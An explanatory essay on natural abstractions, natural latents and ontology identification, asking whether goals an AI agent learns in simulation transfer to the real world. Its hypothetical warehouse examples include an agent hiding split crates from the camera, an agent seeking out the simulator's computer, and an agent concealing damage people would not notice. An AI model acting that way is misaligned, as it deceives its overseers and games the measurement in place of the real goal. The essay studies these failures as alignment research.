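# Natural abstractions as a prediction about which simulated goals transfer to reality

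## The prediction and the terms it uses

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about how minds form concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), has developed it since about 2020. He proposes that the physical world has compact summaries, such as "tree" or "wheel", and that very different learners, including humans and machines, come to use roughly the same ones. If he is right, an AI that learns inside a simulated world should form many of the concepts it would have formed in the real one, at least where the two worlds work alike. A goal it acquires about simulated things might then carry over to their real counterparts. The transfer prediction is that this will happen if the concept of the thing is a natural abstraction in both worlds.

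### Learning by reward in a simulator

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent, which may be the control program of a robot or a language model that operates software, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. In a board game the reward can be as simple as 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, as in an example from *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025). The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Over very many attempts, training adjusts the policy so that actions which lead to high reward become more likely. In the standard formulation, which Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, also use, training looks for the policy with the highest value of

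$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here s is the state of the environment at step t, a is the action the policy chooses, R is the reward function, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expression is the average total reward the policy earns, with this discount applied. No term in it stands for a goal inside the agent. The reward function is part of the training set-up, and what the agent comes to pursue is a separate question.

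A simulator is a program that takes the present state and the agent's action, then computes the next state and what the agent's sensors would show. Developers like simulators because a simulated crash damages no equipment and because modern ones can run thousands of robots at once. But most robot simulators sacrifice accuracy by treating objects as perfectly rigid, using simplified formulas for friction and contact, and leaving out wear. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the simulated and the real environment the reality gap. They distinguish it from the performance gap, the difference between the rewards that one policy earns in the two environments. A policy can score well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulated physics and then fail in reality. Even when the reality gap is wide, though, a policy can do well in reality if it is robust to the differences.

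The survey *World Models* (2026) still lists the move from simulation to reality among the most significant practical obstacles in its field. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes the same problem for language models that call software tools, with noisy text in place of a robot's sensor noise and temporary software errors in place of its faulty motors.

### Where a goal can land

Suppose developers train an agent to move crates around a simulated warehouse without damaging them. The simulator stores damage as one number per crate, which starts at 0 and rises with every hard knock. It also draws a dark scuff on any crate whose number has risen. The agent sees the warehouse through simulated cameras and loses reward whenever a crate's number rises. After training, it handles crates gently, and the developers put it to work in a real warehouse with wooden crates.

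On one behavioural definition, by MacDermott and colleagues, this agent is directed at the goal of keeping crates undamaged to the extent that we can predict its choices well by supposing that it is optimising for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, show a difficulty with this definition using a mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese in a maze. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of it, or an end to its hunger, and all of these goals predict the same turns in the same maze. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is only a sign of how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective measure.

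The transfer prediction can withstand much of this scepticism, because goals that produce the same behaviour in one environment may produce different behaviour in another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) credits Amin and Singh with showing that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions. One of these is that the observer can design new environments and watch the agent in each. The real warehouse is a new environment too, although nobody designed it to distinguish between the candidate goals.

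The other answer depends on what is inside the agent. According to the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an agent's goals are specified in terms of its world model, the internal picture it uses to predict what will happen. A system that maximises the number of paperclips must represent paperclips somewhere. The transfer prediction relies on this richer notion of a goal as a link between what the agent works towards and one of its concepts. The prediction would not apply to an agent that had learned only reflexes, such as slowing down near brown rectangles, because it would have no such link.

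In the real warehouse, the agent's goal may turn out to concern real crates. The agent then avoids splitting boards and crushing corners, perhaps even in ways the simulator never modelled. Or its goal may concern something that was only correlated with undamaged crates in training, such as a camera view without scuffs. The agent might then turn the good side of a split crate towards the camera and carry on. When an agent competently pursues such an unintended goal in new situations, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation.

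The remaining possibility is that the goal stays tied to the simulated crates or the stored number, neither of which exists in a real warehouse. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a similar case, in which a mouse seeks cheese in a maze that has none. All paths are then equally good, and an observer cannot tell whether the mouse is seeking cheese or wandering aimlessly. An agent with such a goal might keep treating real crates gently out of habit, or it might neglect them. If it were capable enough to know how it came about, it might look for a computer still running the simulator. These agents all keep the stored numbers low and earn the same reward, so the training record may not distinguish them.

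### Abstractions and the hypothesis about them

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps what is useful for predicting other things and drops the rest. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle. It contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), yet six numbers are enough to fix its position and orientation, with a few more for the lid. His written introduction to the subject, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), gives a reason why so few numbers can be enough, using the example of balls bouncing around in a box. Any small uncertainty about where the balls started grows until we know nothing about their individual positions and speeds. We can still know the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box, which are the quantities in the ideal gas law.

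Different minds might therefore settle on the same summaries, because most of the remaining detail has no effect that any of them could predict. Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction of movement, but not how each hair moves, and an animal with quite different purposes wouldn't need that detail either.

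Wentworth splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

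He regards the first two as empirical claims. He hopes to settle the third partly by proof, and his later work on natural latents (hidden variables that meet two exact conditions) is part of that effort. AISafety.info, an introductory site, judged in 2024 that the few available comparisons between humans, animals and AI systems fitted the hypothesis, but that the theory still lacked a good technical definition.

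Convergence is the claim closest to the transfer prediction, but it doesn't establish it, because it compares different learners in the same world, while transfer is about one learner moving to a different world. Lang, Chan and Jenner note that a person who has never seen snow will have no concept of it, but will learn it from very few examples once some falls. Similarly, an agent from a simulator in which crates never get wet will have no concept of water damage, but may well learn it quickly in a real warehouse with a leaking roof. Convergence doesn't settle whether the agent's old goal would then extend to soaked crates.

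### "Alignment By Default"

Wentworth had already connected shared concepts with goals in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*. He asked whether AI might end up with human values without any special technique if developers just kept scaling up deep learning and trying whatever seemed to work.

Wentworth starts with the example of trees. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain the trees, but nothing in it would be labelled "tree", and finding them in the data would be hard. In neural networks that learn to predict images, however, researchers have found that a single neuron, or a simple direction in the network's internal activity, responds to trees. Wentworth argues that this happens because a network doesn't have the capacity to track every molecule, so it uses the summaries that carry information over a distance, and "tree" is one of these. He then argues that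 "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that human values are part of the information in it, much as a branching pattern is part of the information in "tree". He put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal encoding of human values at about 70%.

The second half of the argument is about what further training does with that encoding. Any data about what people want is only a proxy for what they want, but a system that already has a concept of human values can score well by using it directly. For this to happen, the data must be good enough to favour that concept, yet noisy enough that the system never learns to model the process that produced the data, which would score better. Wentworth conceded that it might be impossible to meet both conditions. Given the encoding, he put the chance of success at 10–20%, which multiplied by the 70% gives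 7–14%. His overall estimate was about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long run.

The argument looks weaker in one respect when applied to the warehouse. The counterpart of "the process that produced the data" is the simulator's bookkeeping, and the data has no noise because the reward follows the stored number exactly, on every crate and every day. An agent that modelled the bookkeeping would therefore never lose reward by doing so. The order of learning also matters. Wentworth's system learns its concepts by predicting the real world, before anyone rewards it. An agent that starts from nothing in the simulator has to form its concept of damage and its goal together, from simulated crates alone. One that has first learned from real images and text is closer to the case he had in mind. On the other hand, damage to a crate is far simpler than human values, so his 10% estimate for human values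 does not translate into odds for crates.

### What has to hold for a goal to transfer

The transfer prediction includes only one condition, but five must hold for the warehouse agent to protect real crates.

1. The simulator and reality share the relevant regularity. Real damage has to behave, in the respects that matter, as the stored number does: hard knocks cause it, careful handling prevents it, and it does not heal.
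2. The learner forms the concept that captures this regularity. An agent might get by on rules of thumb about speed and distance and never represent damage at all.
3. The goal attaches to that concept, and not to scuffs, slow movement or the stored number.
4. The concept picks out the real counterpart after transfer. Real light and real timber look different from rendered ones, and the agent must still recognise a cracked board as damage.
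5. The match survives strong optimisation. An agent that searches hard enough may find something that satisfies its concept of an undamaged crate and not the human one, such as a solid block of the right size and colour.

If damage is a natural abstraction in both worlds, that largely satisfies the first two conditions and helps with the fourth, but it does very little for the third. Two chess players both think in terms of material, open files and king safety, yet they want opposite outcomes. Similarly, a saboteur in the warehouse needs the same concept of damage as a careful worker. A good grasp of human concepts can even make things worse, because an agent that understands which kinds of damage people notice is better able to hide the rest.

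The fourth condition depends on how close together concepts lie. In the LessWrong comments on Wentworth's proposal, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader objected that an abstraction can be useful without being unique, since cultures and scientific schools categorize the same facts differently. Another thought that "justice", which depends on human instincts and cultural history, was less likely to be a natural abstraction than "tree". Wentworth granted to the second reader that people's needs partly decide which abstractions they use, but he held that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another. On his view, a roughly correct pointer therefore has only one possible target, which would explain how people learn a word's meaning from a handful of examples. Damage seems to be a hard case for this reply, because visible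 marks, loss of strength and harm to the contents are all concepts that people use, but they coincide in a simulator that records damage as one number per crate.

Wentworth takes the fifth condition seriously. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he writes that if human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's own terms, a powerful system that cared about keeping "humans" around would care about its own version of the concept. It would replace people with something that fitted that version and needed fewer resources. He gave about 10–20% weight to the view that the hypothesis basically fails in this way.

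He has stronger doubts about the third condition. In the comments on the same essay, he wrote that he does not expect current training methods to point an AI robustly in any direction its builders intend. Goals could still transfer, because an unintended goal can transfer too. Real crates also get scuffed, so an agent that learned in simulation to keep scuffs out of view would have many chances to do the same in a real warehouse.

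## The theory: when two learners must share a concept, and where a simulator breaks the guarantee

*Natural Latents* (2025), which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, is his fullest attempt so far to prove part of the convergence claim. They begin with a problem they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: two models can make exactly the same predictions while having completely different internal structures. So two learners both predicting well doesn't show that they share any concept. Wentworth and Lorell ask what else must be true of a concept for one learner to be certain that the other's concepts contain it.

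### Two learners, one set of observations

Alice and Bob each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their observations come in at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, which might be two places or two moments. Each model contains a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that it uses to explain the observations. Alice's is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ, and at the start nothing connects the two.

Wentworth and Lorell assume agreement on observables, meaning that both models give every possible set of observations the same probability:

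$$P[X = x \mid M^A] = P[X = x \mid M^B] \quad \text{for all } x$$

Mᴬ is Alice's model and Mᴮ is Bob's. Alice and Bob may disagree about anything outside X, so the assumption can cover only a small part of what they know.

They also assume mediation: the parts of the observed data are independent of one another once the latent variable is known.

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\, P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

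Rolls of a die with an unknown bias are the standard example. Early rolls help predict later ones, but only because they reveal the bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about later rolls from the early ones.

The other condition, redundancy, requires that each part of the observed data determine the latent variable on its own. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which you can work out from any one of several small patches.

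Each condition is easy to meet alone. A complete copy of X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. A constant is redundant, because either part alone is enough to determine it. A natural latent has to satisfy both conditions, so it must contain everything the parts have in common and nothing that only one of them reveals.

The temperature of a gas satisfies both redundancy and mediation. Consider several small regions, not too close together, of a gas that has settled in a closed container. Temperature is redundant because we can measure it very precisely in any one region. It mediates between the regions because, once we know it, the exact positions and speeds of the particles in one region give us almost no further information about those in another. The particles' chaotic motion has erased every other connection.

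### Why a good model must contain a natural latent

The central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that they are independent given Λ, and a second latent Λ′ can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone. For any fixed value of Λ, the value of Λ′ computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂, yet the two are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Λ′ has just one possible value for each value of Λ.

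Two corollaries follow for natural latents. A natural latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it, making it the smallest possible mediator. It also mediates, so it determines every other redundant latent, making it the largest redundant latent. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observations, each latent determines the other. The two latents are the same variable under different labels, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

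If Alice's latent is natural, she can therefore be sure that it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, assuming that Alice's latent is a mediator. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because both are mediators. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in either case, X₁ alone must determine it and so must X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. A reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that the assumption is needed because a constant, which explains nothing, is a function of every latent Bob could have.

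Suppose Alice's goal is a score u that depends only on Λᴬ. If Λᴬ = f(Λᴮ), then u(f(Λᴮ)) is the same goal written in Bob's terms. So a goal about a natural latent can be translated exactly into any other adequate model of the same observations. The theorem does not imply that an agent will make this translation when its model changes, or that training will give it a goal of this form.

The theorem also does not prove that learners will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect it. A system that must compress its information before predicting will tend to keep the smallest mediator, and one that must cope with losing any single input will tend to track information that is redundant across inputs.

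### Errors in bits

Exact natural latents rarely occur outside idealised examples. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows how fragile they are using the example of two observers who see the same fair coin toss. If we replace one observer's result with an unrelated toss 1% of the time, the information they share falls only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits. But there is no longer any informative quantity that both can compute with certainty, so they no longer have an exact natural latent.

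The theory therefore needs a way to measure near misses. Wentworth and Lorell use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The redundancy error is the entropy that remains in the latent after we see one part of the data. The mediation error measures, also in bits, how far the parts are from being independent once we know the latent. In the approximate version of the theorem, the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ satisfies

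$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where the first error belongs to the mediator Λ and the second to the redundant latent Λ′.

The worked example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match, except when the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The bias mediates exactly, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines Carol's result to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The example needs batches because a single flip gives very little information about the bias.

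Many everyday concepts meet only a looser version of redundancy, in which one view provides all the information about the latent that the other could, but does not fully determine it. A reader of *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural latent* (2025) gave the example of a room's temperature, a mirror that may fog up and skin that may have goose pimples. Given the mirror, the skin adds almost no information about the temperature, but the exact temperature can't be determined from either. If goose pimples appear in about the same temperature range as fog on the mirror, the strict natural latent would be whether the temperature is in that range, which is coarser than the temperature itself. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a strict latent exists whenever a loose one does, with errors of comparable size. The proof in the 2025 post contained an invalid step, and a new proof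 followed a year later.

Noise also sets a minimum size for the errors. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) considers two cameras in opposite corners of a room, with feeds that follow a joint normal distribution. If a concept explains all the agreement between the feeds, the information that the second feed adds about it, after the first, approaches half a bit as the feeds become more alike. It drops to zero only when they are identical. Half a bit can be a small error in practice. If two people watch separate long runs of the same biased die, the second run doubles the first person's data, which always adds half a bit about the bias, however precisely the first person already knew it. Two learners can therefore share a useful concept even though noise prevents them from sharing it perfectly.

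Two simulated cameras can render the same stored number without noise, so exact natural latents are easier to find in a simulator than in the world it imitates.

### What the guarantee covers after the move

The following argument is an inference from the premises of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, since they do not discuss simulators. Let Alice be an agent that learned its model in the simulated warehouse, and let Bob be a foreman with a good model of the real one. The theorem requires both to assign the same probabilities to the observations. They clearly don't for raw camera images, since rendered wood and real wood produce different pixels.

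But the theorem needs only some pair of observations on which the two agree, and the pair can be coarse. X₁ might be whether a crate is intact before a journey across the warehouse, and X₂ whether it is intact afterwards. If the simulator gets the joint frequencies right, including how often crates arrive broken and how often handling breaks them, the guarantee covers any natural latent that those two observations share. It doesn't extend to how wet timber behaves if the simulator has no water. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can still tell an intact crate from a broken one in real wood.

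The guarantee doesn't cover everything people care about, even if the simulator is perfect. In the discussion of the forum version, one reader noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. For example, no view of an undamaged crate reveals that the vase inside is cracked, so the redundancy error is large in both the simulation and reality.

A trained network may not resemble Alice. She is an ideal reasoner with an explicit probability for everything, and her latents fully explain how her observations are related. In the same discussion, one of the authors replied that anyone trying to apply the work directly to large language models is probably "very deeply confused". The same caution seems right for a robot's policy, which may have learned much less than a full model of its warehouse.

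### A worked example with fragile crates

Suppose each crate is equally likely to be fragile or sturdy, so fragility carries 1 bit of information. The agent gets separate glimpses of a crate, and each one indicates either fragile or sturdy. In the simulator, every glimpse is correct, so a single glimpse removes all uncertainty and the redundancy error is 0.

In the real warehouse, let each glimpse mislead 10% of the time, independently of the others. The uncertainty left after one glimpse is

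$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

Fragility still mediates exactly, because the glimpses have nothing else in common. But the theorem now guarantees only that another adequate model of the glimpses determines fragility to within 2 × 0.469 = 0.938 bits. Fragility had only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, so this guarantee is almost useless.

It becomes useful again if the agent combines several glimpses. If the agent takes nine and goes with the majority, it misjudges a crate only when at least five are wrong, which happens about 0.09% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is at most about 0.010 bits, or about 0.005 if the agent keeps the exact count instead of only the majority.

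| What the agent sees | Chance of misjudging a crate | Redundancy error (bits) | Guaranteed translation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated glimpse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One real glimpse | 10% | 0.469 | 0.938 |
| Majority of nine real glimpses | 0.09% | 0.010 | 0.021 |

Pooling also brings the simulation and reality closer to agreement on observables. Two simulated glimpses of the same crate never disagree, while two real ones disagree 18% of the time. When each real reading is the majority vote of nine glimpses, two readings disagree only about 0.18% of the time.

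All of this depends on the glimpses being independent given the crate's fragility. If someone has put the wrong label on the crate, all nine glimpses may be wrong in the same way, and pooling them doesn't help. The glimpses then share the label as well as the fragility, so fragility no longer mediates between them. The agent also has to know to look more than once. One glimpse was always enough in the simulator, so training never rewarded a second. An agent could bring a good concept of fragility into the real warehouse and still drop one fragile crate in ten because it learned to judge fragility from a single glimpse.

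### Why close agreement is not enough

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that a simulator can nearly match reality without having nearly the same natural latents, at least when the match is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This divergence is roughly the number of bits of evidence needed to move from one distribution to the other.

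The counterexample is a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output is an exact copy of the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ (about one in a million billion). Their distributions are only about 50 bits apart, yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and Bob's is empty, because in his view the input and output share nothing. Each latent meets its conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. With a wider channel and a suitably smaller probability, the difference between the latents grows exponentially with the distance between the distributions.

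Some readers doubted that this matters in practice. One argued that Alice and Bob live in "very epistemically different worlds", and that slightly different training sets are unlikely to differ in this way. Another thought such jumps might be correct behaviour, since one decisive experiment can also overturn a scientist's whole understanding of the brain.

The first reply seems reasonable for a simulator whose friction is a few per cent too low, but it is less reassuring when the simulator leaves out a mechanism. A simulator without water assigns zero probability to a soaked crate, so the divergence of reality from that simulator is infinite.

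Several repairs exist, but none closes the gap completely. In one, agents construct their latents by drawing a fresh copy of each part of the data from what the other parts predict. In the channel example, Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the data. An addition to the post proves a general bound of this kind, but the bound weakens as the number of variables grows. In the forum discussion of the 2025 paper, one author also mentions a version based on Solomonoff induction, which treats every computer program as a possible explanation and gives shorter programs more weight. That version allows the agents to have different expectations, but both must still explain the same data, and an agent that moves from a simulator to reality gets new data.

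A theorem about mixed data looks more useful for designing simulators. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) considers data from several sources mixed in fixed proportions. If a latent is approximately natural over the mixture, and small changes in the proportions don't change its errors, it is approximately natural in each source. A reader illustrated this with pictures of red cars and red apples. A latent that stays natural whatever the share of cars can be about redness, but not about cars or apples.

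The bound depends on how much each source contributes. The redundancy error over the mixture is at least the weighted average of the errors in the separate sources, so if source k makes up a fraction αₖ of the data,

$$\epsilon_k \le \frac{\epsilon_{\text{mixture}}}{\alpha_k}$$

If 10% of an agent's training data came from real warehouses, the error there could be at most ten times the error over the mixture. With 1%, it could be up to a hundred times as large. For a world that was not in the mixture, there is no such limit. The post doesn't mention simulators, but its result gives a reason to train on many different ones and to add real data where possible.

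### Fragile crates on the left shelf

Even perfect agreement on observables would leave a deeper problem, because two different concepts can be indistinguishable in the simulator. Suppose every fragile crate in the simulator stands on the left shelf and every sturdy crate on the right. Anyone who knows a crate's shelf then knows whether it is fragile, and vice versa. If "fragile" is a natural latent over the agent's glimpses, so is "on the left shelf", with exactly the same errors. By the corollary about pairs of natural latents, both labels refer to the same variable in the simulator.

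Suppose that in the real warehouse, half of the fragile crates are on the right shelf and half of the sturdy ones are on the left. Knowing a crate's shelf no longer helps predict whether it is fragile, and the uncertainty about one given the other rises from 0 bits in the simulator to 1 bit. An agent that learned never to stack anything on fragile crates and an agent that learned never to stack anything on the left shelf will have identical training records, but they will treat half of the real crates differently. The theorem can't determine which agent the developers have, because it concerns the information in a model, and the training data contained no information that distinguished the two rules. The CoinRun experiment, in which a game's coin was always at the far right during training, has the same structure.

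A few exceptions in training may not help much. If one simulated crate in a hundred is on the wrong shelf, knowing the shelf leaves at most 0.081 bits of uncertainty about fragility, and an agent that follows the shelf misjudges 1% of crates. Whether training corrects such an agent depends on how the agent learns and how heavily training penalizes its mistakes.

Now suppose the developers put fragile crates on the left in half of the simulated warehouses and on the right in the other half. A clear glimpse of both the crate and its shelf now carries two separate bits, and the natural latent is the pair. A good model of the glimpses has to contain both. The theorem still gives no reason to expect a goal based on one rather than the other, but the reward does, because an agent that follows the left shelf will now fail in half of the warehouses. Shared concepts determine which goals an agent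 can have, and the training environments have to vary enough that pursuing different goals leads to different rewards.

### When the old model has no exact counterpart

Often the observations have no single natural latent. Some crates in a warehouse may share a supplier, others a delivery date, and all of them the same lighting. For such cases, the mathematician Sam Eisenstat developed condensation, a theory that assigns a separate latent to each group of observations that share something. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of his theorem. If two models organise the same observations perfectly by Eisenstat's criteria, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other and the broader latents above it. This extends the guarantee to structured sets of concepts, but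 both models still have to describe the same observations, so the simulator remains a problem.

Long before the work on natural latents, Peter de Blanc (2011) described, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, an agent whose goal has no clear meaning after it replaces its model of the world, or ontology. In one of his examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all.

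Natural latents can resolve this crisis. Here the observations are thermometer readings in distant parts of the region. If both theories predict the same readings, and temperature is a natural latent over them, then temperature is a function of whatever the new theory uses to explain those readings, and the agent can keep its goal. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about scientific concepts, which can survive a change of theory if they are natural latents.

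De Blanc's own procedure does not require a natural latent. It works for models with a finite number of hidden states, in which the agent's action and the current state determine the probability of each next state, and each state determines the probability of each sensor reading. The procedure looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model, O₁, into a probability distribution over the states of the old model, O₀. The agent then values each new state at the average of its scores for the old states, weighted by that distribution. This has the same form as the translation u(f(Λᴮ)), except that φ is a best guess, whereas the theorem guarantees f.

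To find φ, the procedure also looks for a map ψ in the other direction (de Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse). It then requires each model to be able to stand in for the other. Start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, take an action there, and translate the result back. The outcome should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the translated states should lead to the right sensor readings. If T is the table of state changes for an action x, A is the table of sensor readings, and D is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between two tables, then following his description the procedure minimises

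$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. It matched the new right-hand end to the old one with near certainty, so the agent still wants to stand there, as most people would expect. The new middle location had no counterpart, and φ split it almost equally between the two old inner locations.

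This worked partly because of the choice of goal. The agent can recognise the right-hand end at a glance, while the inner locations all look the same. If the goal were to stand at the second location from the left, the same numbers would give the agent 1 point at the second of the five locations and about half a point in the middle. The procedure still gives an answer, but the agent now gets partial credit for standing in the middle, which its original goal did not cover.

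The left shelf would be harder because the old model contains only fragile crates on the left and sturdy crates on the right. A real fragile crate on the right breaks like the first kind but looks like the second to a camera that shows the shelf. The terms for state changes would favour translating it as the first kind, the terms for sensor readings would favour the second, and the result would probably be a compromise. De Blanc adds the two kinds of term without weighting them, and a different weighting could produce a different goal from the same two models.

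De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models. He also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same and leaves it to others to handle changes in them, but a move from simulation to reality usually changes both. Someone also has to build the procedure into the agent, and a network that has learned its goal by trial and error may contain nothing like it. The procedure is therefore better evidence that sensible translations exist than that trained agents will make them.

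### An agent that believes only in classical atoms

*Ontology identification problem*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes what can happen when an agent makes no translation. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a goal refers to inside a model whose contents we don't know in advance. The page's example is an agent with unlimited computing power that is supposed to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

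If the agent can use any computer program as its model, no general method will find the carbon atoms in that model. But if the designers allow only models in which the universe consists of classical atoms, as in physics before the discovery of the nucleus, they can write a goal that counts carbon atoms with the right bonds. That goal will work in every model the agent can consider.

But the real universe isn't made of classical atoms, and the agent's experiments will eventually show effects that no ordinary arrangement of such atoms can produce. The simplest explanation still open to the agent is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would conclude that everything around it is simulated. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and would place no value on the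 real diamonds around it.

The warehouse agent could fail in a similar way. If it could consider only worlds in which every crate has a stored damage number, it would have to explain a real warehouse as some odd product of such a world, and its goal would concern numbers it could never affect. This extreme case of a goal staying tied to the simulator depends on a rigid limit on what the agent can believe. A neural network that keeps learning from real data has no such limit built in, although one that stops learning when training ends may come closer to having one.

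We would like the agent to decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and suggests some ways to start, but gives no formula for it. One could search the new model for anything that fits a description of carbon, such as a thing that forms four bonds in a certain arrangement, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The agent could also ask its programmers, although it would then need to recognise programmers in the new model too. The most ambitious suggestion is to have the agent form its models in a language rich enough that the best model already contains diamond as a category. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that something close to this will happen without any special language.

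Some cases would remain open even then. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and the original goal doesn't indicate whether it counts. Similarly, in the warehouse simulator, the damage number never goes down, but a carpenter can mend a real crate. Whether a mended crate is undamaged depends on what the owner wants from it, so comparing the simulation with reality can't settle the question.

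One commenter on the page objected that the whole problem is an artefact of the diamond example, which invites designers to write the goal directly into a model of the world. The commenter argued that whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again after its model of physics changes. This applies fairly well to agents that learn by trial and error, since nobody writes their goals into a model by hand. An agent that learned to recognise damage from simulated pictures can probably learn to recognise it from real ones. But the reward that connected the concept to the agent's behaviour may be gone, and the old goal may not transfer to the new concept. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world at all is a real problem.

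## The objection that concepts depend on the learner as well as the world

Alice and Bob, the ideal learners in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, receive the same observations, already divided into the same parts. Real learners differ in their senses, bodies, tasks and computing power, and several critics think these differences help determine which concepts a learner forms. If the critics are right, two networks may represent crates similarly mainly because they are alike. An agent with an unusual simulated body might then form unusual concepts, however accurate its simulator is.

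### Convergent evolution as a model

Jan Kulveit, who researches complex systems at Charles University in Prague, makes this case by analogy with convergent evolution in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026). Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. The resemblance also depends on both having a spine. Squid hunt in the same sea without one, and they look nothing like sharks. Similarly, Kulveit expects different learners to arrive at the same abstraction if they learn from similar data under similar pressures, but the agreement may be lost if the architecture or the training changes.

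Kulveit distinguishes several levels of shared environment. All learners in our universe encounter the same physics, including objects that persist and causes that have effects. Human concepts also centre on objects of roughly a metre and a kilogram, and on events that last about a second. A learner that relies on sonar or smell will form different concepts from one that relies on sight. Systems that learn from human text and pictures also share an environment that people made. So he would expect visiting aliens to know arithmetic and geometry. If they lived at our scale, they would probably also have concepts like "container" and "obstacle", and if they studied us, "chair" and "promise" as well.

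Kulveit accepts that learners converge, but he doesn't think this shows that the shared concept is a feature of the world. Most of the evidence for natural abstractions fits his weaker claim equally well. Both views predict that two networks with similar designs and similar data will share concepts, so agreement between learners supports Wentworth's view over Kulveit's only when they have little in common except the world.

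### Image classifiers under pressure

Kulveit's main example is neural networks that classify images. They mostly agree with people on ordinary photographs, but a search can find a barely noticeable change to a picture of an apple that makes a network confidently label it a toaster. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, explain such failures as a mismatch between how people and networks classify images, which agree in most cases but not all. They also note that a change designed to fool one network often fools networks of other designs, but not people. This fits Kulveit's view well because it suggests that networks share some ways of classifying images with each other that they don't share with us.

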